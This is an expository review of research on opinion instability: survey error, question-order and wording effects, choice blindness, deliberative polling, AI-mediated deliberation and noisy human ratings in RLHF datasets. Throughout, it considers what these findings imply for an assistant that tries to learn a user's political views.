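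Defining a party's position as the majority view of its supporters can make random error look like imitation. Suppose that 80 percent of a party's supporters favor a policy and 20 percent oppose it, that none of them ever change their minds, and that everyone accidentally misreports their view 10 percent of the time. When asked again, people who gave the majority answer would repeat it about 88 percent of the time. People who gave the minority answer would repeat it only about 65 percent of the time, because nearly a third of them had answered by mistake. The gap is more than 20 points even though nobody imitated the party. The same thing happens with values, since an answer that fits a person's values is less likely to be a mistake, but the effect is smaller if values predict opinions less well than party does. So the size of the party gap is not good evidence of imitation by itself.

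Panel data have limits that better coding wouldn't remove. Dias measured whether people agreed with their party before he measured whether their opinion lasted, so the later stability can't have caused the earlier agreement. But something else could have caused both. Someone who cares deeply about nuclear power may join a party because it opposes nuclear power, and keep the opinion because they care. Or a value that the panels didn't measure may have led them to both the party and the opinion. Dias acknowledges this and tests only whether the data support the assumption that stability is a sign of principle. He makes a good case that the assumption is poor. The claim that stable opinions come from party leaders depends more on the experiments and the Danish reversals, where a change in the party's position came first.

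### The easiest opinions to learn

If Dana's view of the carbon tax matches her party's, an assistant can learn it easily, because she will probably repeat it when asked again and the assistant could often have guessed it from her party alone. But personalization also adds the least in this case, since most of the party's other supporters would get the same result. If she got the opinion from the party's leaders, the assistant would be fitting itself to their views, and it would have to relearn hers whenever they changed position.

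Dana's disagreements with her party would reveal more about her, but they are harder to learn. In the German panel, even among opinions that matched people's values, those that conflicted with their party were 21.5 percentage points less likely to stay on the same side. An assistant that kept only the answers Dana had repeated would therefore discard many of her disagreements and make her seem closer to her party than she is. If it kept every answer, it would keep her real disagreements along with her slips and guesses, and it couldn't easily tell them apart.

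## Experiments on how questions shape answers

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that people answer from whichever of their conflicting reasons come to mind, so whoever asks the question influences the answer by bringing some of those reasons to mind. They reject the assumption that each answer either expresses a person's view or misses it. An assistant makes that assumption when it tries to separate Dana's real disagreements with her party from her slips and guesses.

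### Six reasons for, four against

Zaller and Feldman define a consideration as a reason for favoring one side of an issue. In their model, people answer a question by averaging the considerations they recall. Which ones they recall depends partly on chance, although recent thoughts come to mind more easily.

Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains where considerations come from with a three-step model: receive, accept and sample. Suppose a politician argues that heating subsidies waste public money. Dana receives this message if she hears and understands it, which is more likely if she follows politics. She accepts it unless she notices that it conflicts with her values, and noticing this also takes some political knowledge. If she accepts the message, it becomes another consideration that she may sample the next time someone asks her about the subsidy.

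People who pay a moderate amount of attention can therefore be the easiest to persuade. Suppose people with low, medium and high attention have a 20, 50 and 90 percent chance of receiving a message, and those who receive it have a 90, 60 and 20 percent chance of accepting it. The message then persuades 18 percent of people with low attention, 30 percent with medium attention and 18 percent with high attention.

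Now suppose Dana has six considerations in favor of the subsidy and four against it, and answers from the first one that comes to mind. If each is equally likely to do so, the chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

That is barely better than a coin flip, even though she leans toward the subsidy and none of her considerations have changed. She would be more likely to repeat her answer if she recalled more of them, and much more likely if they mostly agreed. The table shows the chance of a repeated answer for people who recall several different considerations at random and go with the majority.

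| Considerations recalled | 6 for, 4 against | 8 for, 2 against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 68% |
| 3 | 56% | 88% |
| 5 | 61% | 100% |

Dana differs both from someone with a nonattitude, who has nothing to recall, and from someone with a fixed view, who has one right answer that a better question would elicit more often. She has no single right answer, so the most accurate record an assistant could make is that she is torn and leans slightly toward the subsidy. Her answers alone wouldn't reveal this, because someone with a fixed view who misreported it 40 percent of the time would give the same ones. But if people answer from what comes to mind, their reasons should change along with their answers, and reminding them of one side should move them toward it.

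### Asking people for their reasons

Zaller and Feldman studied the reasons behind people's answers to a 1987 survey about guaranteed jobs, government services and aid to Black Americans. Interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and reached 360 of them again in June. A randomly chosen half answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The others discussed the main ideas in the question before answering.

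Between 36 and 48 percent of people who answered first showed some sign of ambivalence, depending on the issue, compared with about 75 percent of those who discussed the ideas first. Ambivalent people also gave less stable answers. In the group that answered first, people whose remarks all favored one side gave the same answer in both months about 90 percent of the time. People whose remarks were evenly split did so 50 to 59 percent of the time, though there were only 7 to 11 of them on each issue.

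Most conflicting remarks came from different interviews rather than the same one. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education, but in June wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. Remarks from a single interview hardly predicted whether someone would change their answer, so an assistant can't rely on people to sound hesitant when their views are mixed.

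People's remarks matched their answers much more closely when they answered before making the remarks (correlations of 0.67 to 0.83) than when they answered after (0.31 to 0.57). Zaller and Feldman attribute much of the gap to errors in classifying the remarks. But people who have just given an answer may also think up reasons to support it, so the lower correlations are better evidence that considerations produce answers.

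Zaller and Feldman predicted that people who think before answering would recall more considerations and so give more stable answers, but their answers were not more stable. Among the least politically aware, answers on guaranteed jobs correlated at 0.45 between the two months when people discussed the issue first, and at 0.68 when they didn't. The comparison is flawed, because only people who answered without discussing the issue first could say they had no interest in it, and many of the least certain did. Still, Zaller and Feldman cite experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson in which giving reasons made people's stated attitudes less reliable, perhaps because reasons are easier to put into words than feelings. Asking Dana to reason aloud before she rates a policy may not improve her rating.

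### Changing the question

When someone asks Dana about the subsidy, the question may bring out part of a mixed view she already has, it may prompt a passing answer with little behind it, or answering may leave her with a view that she keeps. Researchers often describe all three as "constructing" an opinion, but they have different consequences for an assistant, and different experiments provide evidence for each.

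In a 1940 experiment, Donald Rugg asked two comparable groups different versions of a question about speeches against democracy. Among people with an opinion, 54 percent of one group would "forbid" such speeches, while 75 percent of the other would "not allow" them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who wrote the classic collection of such experiments, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), still found a large gap in the 1970s. The word "forbid" presumably sounds harsher and so reminds people of what they dislike about censorship.

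The order of questions can matter even more. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37 percent of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favored, the figure rose to 73 percent. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got about 55 and 75 percent. The earlier question probably made people think about fairness, which is a good reason to change one's answer. Changing who asks can have a similar effect. In 1986, one poll found that 37 percent of Black Americans approved of Ronald Reagan, and another found 23 percent. In the second poll, Black interviewers told people the study was about what Black Americans think.

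The best evidence that order effects come from mixed views is that Tourangeau and colleagues found them only among people who said they had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it important. People who consider an issue important are unlikely to be making up an opinion on the spot. Among this group, earlier questions moved answers by an average of 19 percentage points, ranging from 4 points on abortion to 36 on defense spending. But not every change to a question matters. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) found that changing how questions framed an issue altered the pattern of support in only two of four issue areas.

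Other experiments show that some answers reflect much weaker views. Schuman and Presser found that offering a "no opinion" option typically increased the share of people who chose it by around 20 percentage points. In the 1987 survey, 38 percent of the least politically aware gave no opinion when they could say they weren't interested, compared with 4 percent when they couldn't. Even among the most aware, the figures were 16 and 3 percent. An assistant that asks Dana to rate policies from 1 to 5, without a way to decline, will therefore collect many opinions that she would not otherwise have claimed to have.

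People also give opinions on laws that don't exist. George Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked residents of the Cincinnati area about repealing the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which the researchers had invented. About a third took a side. Schuman and Presser got a similar result with a real but obscure farm trade bill, and the share taking a side fell to about a tenth when the question let people say they had no opinion.

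Nobody could have had a view of the Public Affairs Act before the interview, so answers about it are the clearest cases of passing answers. But they aren't random. In *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, Patrick Sturgis and Patten Smith (2010) studied invented issues in Britain and concluded that people work out what the question probably means and answer that, drawing on their party loyalties and current political debates. An answer about an invented law can therefore reveal something about a person's general outlook. If Dana opposes a "Household Energy Act" she has never heard of, an assistant may learn that she distrusts government programs, but it shouldn't record a position on the act.

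### Preferences that depend on the method

Perhaps these effects occur only because people know little about policy. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a similar problem in a much simpler setting, with gambles whose odds and prizes participants could see. One pair in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971) was:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
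- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

Participants chose between gambles with similar average payoffs, such as a safer one that pays $3.95 on average and a riskier one that pays $3.94. They often chose the safer gamble, but when asked to name a price for each, they often put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 73 percent of 173 participants priced the riskier gamble higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

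This is a preference reversal, in which the method of asking changes which of two options people favor. The usual explanation is that people choosing between gambles concentrate on the odds, while people setting a price start from the amount they could win. Random error can't easily explain the pattern, because reversals in the opposite direction were much rarer. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, using whatever the task makes prominent.

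The same could happen if Dana had to choose between a heating subsidy and a tax cut on one occasion and rate them separately on another. Repeating either method wouldn't show which one gave her real preference, if either did. These experiments show that answers depend on the task, but they don't show that the task gives people a lasting new preference.

### Defending answers that people never gave

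In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) of Lund University in Sweden tested whether people recognize their own opinions by secretly reversing statements they had rated. They asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some concerned current controversies, such as whether large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden. When participants turned back a page, a strip of paper came off and exposed the opposite statements beside their original ratings. A person who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to have agreed with permitting it.

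The experimenters asked participants to read these statements aloud and explain their ratings, and restated each position to prevent misunderstanding. Even so, 69 percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said. This failure to notice is called choice blindness. People noticed changes to extreme ratings more often, but they still missed 31 percent of reversals at the very ends of the scale.

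Later studies took place during election campaigns. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) gave Swedish voters a form with 12 statements on issues that divided the left and right coalitions, such as whether to raise gas taxes. While a participant filled in the form, the experimenter prepared a copy with answers favoring the other coalition and then stuck it over the original. The participant and experimenter then discussed some of the answers and tallied them to see which coalition they favored.

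*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich et al., 2017) adapted the method for Argentina's presidential election, in person and online. In *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson et al., 2020), people in New York compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on traits such as experience, and the researchers then moved the ratings toward the middle.

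| Election | Altered answers that people corrected | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2010 | 22% | Voting intentions moved 16 points on a 100-point scale |
| Argentina, 2015, in person | 40% | Nobody switched candidates |
| Argentina, 2015, online | 45% | No significant change in voting intentions |
| United States, 2016 | 12% | No change in ratings of the candidates' competence |

(The Swedish and American figures cover only the answers that participants had to explain.)

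In Sweden, 92 percent of participants accepted a total that contradicted their voting intention or, if they were undecided, their original answers. Hall and colleagues report that 48 percent were willing to consider changing coalitions, but this includes people who were undecided from the start. The changes in voting intention are more informative. Ten percent switched sides, and another 19 percent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. In a comparison group whose answers were not altered, voting intentions moved by less than 2 points.

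The Argentine results suggest that people can defend an altered answer on an issue without reconsidering their vote. Participants there said they had strong feelings against the other candidate, or that the questions had left out what mattered to them. The online version was also a weaker test, because it didn't add up participants' answers and only told them that an algorithm had matched them to the other candidate. In the American study, 94 percent of participants justified their new "open-minded" score, for example by saying they liked to think of themselves as moderate, but their ratings of the candidates' competence didn't change.

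Accepting an altered answer may not mean fully believing it. Rieznik and colleagues found that people were less confident in altered answers even when they did not correct them, and the researchers interpret this as unconscious detection. But the website moved every altered answer to a mild position near the middle of the scale, where people are usually less confident. Politeness might also keep some people from objecting, although the experimenters invited corrections and almost no one suspected a trick.

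Choice blindness is also a reason to distrust people's explanations. If Dana can fluently explain an answer she never gave, a good explanation isn't much evidence that she held the view beforehand.

### When a false answer lasts

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people keep views they have wrongly accepted as their own. The first experiment had 140 participants, mostly young and recruited at Lund University, and the second had 232. Participants rated policies on a tablet. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the software had moved to the other side of the scale. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. They rated the same policies again a few minutes later and after about a week.

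| Answers now on the opposite side from the original | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not altered | 11–13% | 12–17% |
| Altered and corrected | 6–10% | 8–10% |
| Altered and accepted | 67–73% | 41–47% |

The low figures for unaltered answers show that people could give much the same answer again when nobody interfered. But the high figures for accepted answers exaggerate the effect of the trick, because people who failed to notice it probably had weaker views to begin with. A fairer comparison includes all altered answers, whether or not people corrected them, because the software chose at random which answers to alter. Compared with unaltered answers, the altered ones moved about 12 or 13 points toward the false position on a 100-point scale within minutes, and 5 to 7 points of that shift remained after a week.

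Half of the participants had to explain their answers, while the others only had to confirm them. Among people who accepted an altered answer, those who explained it had moved about 20 points after a week, compared with 10 for those who only confirmed it. This suggests that defending a view makes people believe it more. But participants who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the alterations, so those who still accepted them may have been more persuadable. Across all altered answers, explaining made no significant difference.

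Strandberg and colleagues don't consider the participants irrational. People partly work out what they think from what they remember saying, and a written record is normally a good guide. An assistant with a faulty memory could therefore change someone's views by accident. If it wrongly told Dana that she supported the carbon tax and asked her why, she might come up with reasons and still partly support the tax afterward. The experiments followed people for only a week, so they can't show whether such a view would last for months.

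### Repeated questions without a trick

Ordinary survey questions might also have a lasting effect on people's opinions, simply by making them think. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning. Pew Research Center (2021) gives the example of someone who is asked about a politician, looks up more information and forms a new opinion. If this happened often, panel surveys, which provide much of the evidence on whether opinions are stable, would partly be measuring the effect of their own interviews.

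Pew Research Center found no evidence that repeatedly interviewing its American panel had biased its estimates of partisanship, voting, news consumption or political discussion, although the interviews slightly increased voter registration. This is more reassuring about party loyalty than about obscure policies, on which people have more room to form a view. *Monitoring Attitudes Over Time* (2025) examines the hypothesis that repeated questions change attitudes by making people reflect on the topic. An unchanged average wouldn't rule this out, since supporters and opponents could both become firmer in their views.

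*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reran six well-known political science experiments with 13,163 American adults, varying whether participants gave their opinion only after the experiment or also before it. If stating an opinion committed people to it, the experiment should have had less effect on those asked beforehand. The paper recommends asking beforehand in most cases, which would be poor advice if one answer usually fixed a person's view. So the evidence that asking leaves a lasting view is strongest when someone gives people a false answer, and much weaker for honest questions.

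### Who resists

Interest in politics does not reliably protect people from these effects. In the Swedish election study, people who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views corrected no more answers than others did. Sturgis and Smith found that people who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on invented issues, while people who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to. The one partial exception is the park study, where politically active people noticed more reversals on current controversies than on abstract principles.

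Confidence in a particular answer is a better predictor of whether someone will correct it. In the two experiments on lasting change, people's average confidence was 70 and 77 out of 100 in the answers they later corrected, and 56 and 58 in those they accepted. People who did well on a short test of careful reasoning also corrected more answers. An assistant would therefore learn more by asking Dana how sure she is about the carbon tax than by asking how closely she follows politics.

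Resistance also depends on the subject. Question order hardly affected views on abortion, even among people with mixed feelings, and the altered ratings of Clinton and Trump didn't change what people thought of the candidates' competence. In a later reflection on his book, Zaller acknowledged that his model leaves out some attitudes that are harder to shape. The model fits best on issues where people have heard arguments on both sides and never had to choose between them, which probably describes most of the policies an assistant would ask about.

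## Experiments with information and discussion

If Dana recalled all ten of her considerations about the heating subsidy at once, the six in favor would always outweigh the four against. Deliberative polling, introduced by the political scientist James Fishkin, aims at something similar by having people hear and discuss both sides before they answer. Some people think an assistant should follow the considered opinion people report afterward instead of their first answer. But discussion also gives people new considerations, so a considered opinion could be a fuller version of their earlier view or a different one.

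### A weekend in Dallas

The organizers of a deliberative poll first survey a random sample of the public. They then give participants briefing materials, which advisers with opposing views have checked for balance. Participants discuss the arguments in small moderated groups and agree on questions for panels of competing experts. At the end they answer the same survey again, in private. They don't vote as a group or try to reach a consensus. Where possible, a control group answers the survey both times without the briefings or discussions.

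*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. In groups of about 13, they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) before and after the weekend, as did a control group of 844 voters.

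The researchers concentrated on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of them, and the comparison with the control group confirmed the change on 20. Some of the largest shifts were:

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
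| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

Republicans' average rating of using taxes or other market incentives to reduce emissions rose from 4.2 to 5.2. Those who started at 0 moved to 2.5 on average. Random error alone would have raised their average somewhat, because ratings can't go below 0. But on all 26 proposals, people who started at the ends of the scale moved toward the other side significantly more than similar people in the control group.

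### Ten months later

For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows the participants' averages.

| | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
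| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

In every area except health care, participants' average position after ten months was closer to where it started than to where it was at the end of the weekend. The remaining shifts seem to disappear once changes in the control group are taken into account. This would be expected if people have settled baselines and the weekend influenced them strongly but temporarily. They may also have really changed their minds in Dallas and changed them back during a bitter election campaign. Either way, an assistant that replaced participants' old answers with their considered opinions would, on average, have been further from their views the following summer than one that kept the old answers.

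Fishkin and colleagues argue that this reversion doesn't undermine deliberative polls as public consultation, which is meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh. That defense is reasonable for a government deciding on a policy this month, but much weaker for an assistant that relies on a stored opinion for a year.

The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on how people voted. In October 2020, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Some of this gap probably existed before the weekend, since participants were slightly more liberal and better educated. To account for this, the researchers used the control group to predict how participants would vote from their background and earlier views. The predictions were accurate for most participants, but those with policy scores between 3 and 5 were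 more likely to choose Biden than predicted.

Votes are also an indirect test of whether considered opinions are closer to what people really want. Policy scores predicted the vote more strongly among participants than in the control group, which Fishkin and colleagues take as a sign that deliberation helped people vote according to their policy views. But participants' considered opinions, scored at the end of the weekend, predicted their votes a year later about as strongly as their opinions from before it. A more direct test would measure people's basic values, as Dias did, and check whether their opinions fit those values better after deliberation. Moving away from the party line isn't enough to show a better fit, because people may move away from a position that suited them.

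### What depends on the room

If deliberation revealed views people already held in some form, it shouldn't matter much whom they discussed the issue with. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) examines three online deliberative polls in which an automated moderator gave each speaker up to 45 seconds. One, in 2021, randomly assigned 617 participants from American colleges and universities to 116 rooms. The researchers had a language model rate each of 6,232 statements as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2).

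A one-point difference in a room's average statement was associated with a 1.6-point difference in how far the room's opinion moved on a scale from 0 to 10. If Dana could take part twice, once in a room where the average statement on a carbon tax was neutral and once in a room where it was 1.5, her considered opinion would be about 0.8 points more favorable in the second room.

This doesn't prove that the statements changed anyone's mind, because people who had already warmed to a proposal while reading the briefing would also speak in its favor. But the relationship was nearly as strong (1.2 points) among people who said nothing about the proposal. Since people were randomly assigned to rooms, it's hard to explain their shift except by what they heard. The relationship was also stronger in rooms where speakers gave better justifications. Deliberation is supposed to work that way, but Dana's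 view still depends partly on which good arguments people in her room happened to make.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more pessimistic. He argues that discussion makes like-minded people more extreme because they mostly hear arguments for their own side and want to fit in. Organizers of deliberative polls try to prevent this by using mixed groups, balanced briefings and private answers. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, covering discussions of all kinds, that found about as many reports of increased polarization as of decreased.

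The two larger polls, which Meta helped to run in 2022 and 2023, had control groups, so we can compare how much participants' views shifted relative to one another with and without deliberation. On a typical question in 2022, in about 62 percent of pairs of participants, the one who supported a proposal more before deliberation still supported it more afterward. Chance would give 50 percent. (Goyal and colleagues report this as a rank correlation of 0.248.) In the control group, the figure was 65 percent. In 2023, the figures were 66 percent with deliberation and 69 percent in the control group.

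So most of the changes in people's answers happened without deliberation. Few people would have had firm views on the topics, governance of the Metaverse and rules for generative AI. Deliberation may also have replaced some random changes with real ones, but these figures don't distinguish the two. To find out whether considered opinions are less noisy than first answers, researchers would have to ask participants the same questions at least twice after the discussion and compare their consistency with the control group's.

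### Who writes the briefing

Everyone in a deliberative poll normally gets the same materials, so its results can't show what people would have concluded from different ones. In Dallas, opinions moved left in four areas and right on the economy, which is some evidence against a general political slant in the materials. But the choice of arguments in a balanced briefing can still lead people toward a conclusion, and the briefing also determines which proposals they consider.

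This matters most on new subjects, where people know little beyond what the organizers tell them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on Colorado's proposals for regulating algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum that involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, nonprofit groups and academics checked the forum's briefings.

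Participants in the forum favored agents for low-risk tasks. They were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action first. They also preferred agents that ask users about cultural norms over agents that assume them. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarizes an earlier controlled experiment in which people became more supportive of using AI in decision processes after they learned about specific uses. Organizers who picked less successful uses might have found the opposite.

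Deliberation also leads people to form opinions they didn't have before. In the 2022 Metaverse poll, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent among participants and from 9.4 to 7.6 percent in the control group. These new opinions are probably better informed than the ones people make up about invented laws.

### The Habermas Machine

Deliberative polls are expensive, so researchers have tried using AI to do some of the work. Google DeepMind researchers tested a system that writes statements a group can agree on (Tessler et al., 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

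Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how the mediation works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32. A personalized reward model then predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticize the winner, and the system writes new versions for another vote. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

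The 2024 paper reports that its 5,734 participants preferred these statements to ones by human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI statements at more than 56 percent, modestly above the 50 percent that would mean no preference. Groups were less divided after the process, but groups that only shared their opinions were not. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

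The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. This suggests that a single paragraph from a person can help a model predict which statements that person will endorse. But people can endorse a group statement without holding the view it expresses. Dana might accept "a carbon tax could be fair if the government returned the money to households" as the best her group could do, and still oppose the tax. An assistant that stored the statement as her opinion would be recording a compromise she made with the group.

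The system also searches for agreement, which deliberative polls avoid by design. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a critic who argues that Habermas himself didn't want discussion steered toward consensus.

Later projects have tried to reduce the human effort further. Low and colleagues point out that people using the Habermas Machine must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Their platform, Habermolt, leaves this to agents that represent the users. That saves time, but Dana wouldn't hear the arguments made to her agent. The agent's final position would be a prediction of her considered opinion, and she might not agree with it.

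### Opinions that depend on the procedure

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that the setting in which people state their preferences always partly shapes those preferences. Ordinary polls collect quick opinions on a fixed set of options. Deliberative polls collect more reflective opinions, but the options are still fixed, and the results show what the public would think under conditions most people never experience. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that no procedure can reveal a collective will that exists independently of it. They would use AI summaries of public opinion to help people find a direction, and they warn against treating the summaries as binding decisions.

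Their argument about groups applies less fully to individuals. A group has no opinion until someone decides how to combine its members' answers, but one person can hold a view that barely depends on how the question is asked. Many people hold such views on abortion, though perhaps not on heating subsidies.

There is a practical problem too. Dana has never been to a deliberative poll, so an assistant trying to follow her considered opinion would have to guess it. The average change is little help. If she were a Republican who rated emissions taxes at 3, adding the one-point average shift from Dallas would give 4, but some Republicans moved much further and others presumably not at all. The guess would also depend on which briefing and discussion group the assistant assumed.

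The assistant could instead help Dana think the issue through herself. Revel and Pénigaud propose "AI Reflectors", which ask people about their reasoning and then summarize the views of many participants. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the questioning step with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Before discussing a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, some participants talked for seven minutes with a chatbot. It asked them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing or watched an unrelated video.

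A language model scored the discussion messages for qualities such as justification and respect, and groups that had used the chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher. The effect came mainly from groups whose members disagreed. The timing of opinion change is more relevant to personalization. People who used the chatbot changed their views after talking to it, while the others changed theirs after the group discussion.

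Other evidence suggests that people can change their minds before any discussion. Li and colleagues cite research on citizens' juries, small panels that deliberate on an issue, in which attitudes shifted more while people gathered information and reflected than while they talked. However, Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which information alone changed little. How people reflect may explain some of the difference. In a 2013 experiment by Philip Fernbach and colleagues, people's views became less extreme when they had to explain step by step how a policy would work rather than list reasons for their position.

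An assistant could therefore ask Dana how a carbon tax would affect her heating bill before recording her opinion of the tax. The question might make her answer better informed, but it might also change her answer. The experiment measured opinions only up to the end of the session, so it can't show whether such a change would last a month.

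## Repeated ratings in the data used to train models

Survey researchers learned how unstable opinions are by asking people the same question twice. People who collect ratings to train models rarely do this, so most of their datasets can't show whether a rater would give the same rating the next day. Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two datasets that allow some comparison. They argue that RLHF often trains models on answers that don't reflect preferences at all.

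RLHF relies on three assumptions: raters have preferences, the rating task captures them, and combining many ratings recovers what people want. Critics who want models to respect different values usually dispute the third. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two, which personalization also relies on. Training a reward model on one person's ratings avoids averaging them with other people's, but the ratings still have to express that person's preferences.

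### Four types of rating

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Type | Where the rating comes from | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Nonattitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out | Improve the task and interpret the rating cautiously |
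| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or isn't paying attention | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though perhaps not a firm one | Train on it |

They also propose four checks. Repeating an item later can expose nonattitudes, and rewording it can expose constructed preferences. Changing the order of items can reveal raters who take shortcuts. Comparing several items about the same value can show whether a rater has a coherent position on it.

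None of the four checks detects raters who each interpret a word consistently but differently from one another. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every check, and a reward model will treat their different interpretations as a difference in values.

### Pairs that aren't really repeats

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people talk to 21 language models, partly about values and controversial topics such as abortion. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. The model with the best-rated reply then continued the conversation, giving two replies at each turn.

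In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to fulfill each of 150 requests. They deliberately included many borderline cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points.

| | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs |
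|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 36.7% |

The median for PRISM is much higher than the overall rate, apparently because the two figures describe different sets of pairs. An appendix covers a far larger set of 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9 percent were inconsistent, close to the median of 56.4 percent.

Many pairs in the larger set are probably different replies to the same message. PRISM contains 8,011 opening messages, and four replies to one message make six pairs, so these messages alone could account for up to about 48,000 pairs. If the pairs arose this way, someone who gave one reply 80 and another 40 was simply doing the task. The 56.4 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that the typical rater is inconsistent.

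Even the smaller figures include reasonable differences in ratings. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had both identical prompts and identical replies. In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected different ratings for four of those pairs. Only about 80 of the 240 inconsistencies come from the other three pairs, which they considered equivalent.

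### One greeting, three ratings

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. Ratings in the 44 remaining cases differed by 35 points on average. In one example, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases, or 57 percent, as nonattitudes. That percentage doesn't apply to ratings in general, because they had selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The 25 cases are less than 4 percent of the 683 similar pairs, but that figure doesn't measure how common nonattitudes are either, because people with no preference can repeat a rating by chance.

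The classification also depends heavily on what people were rating.

| Content | Nonattitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Tasks such as writing a story | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Ethical or political content | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

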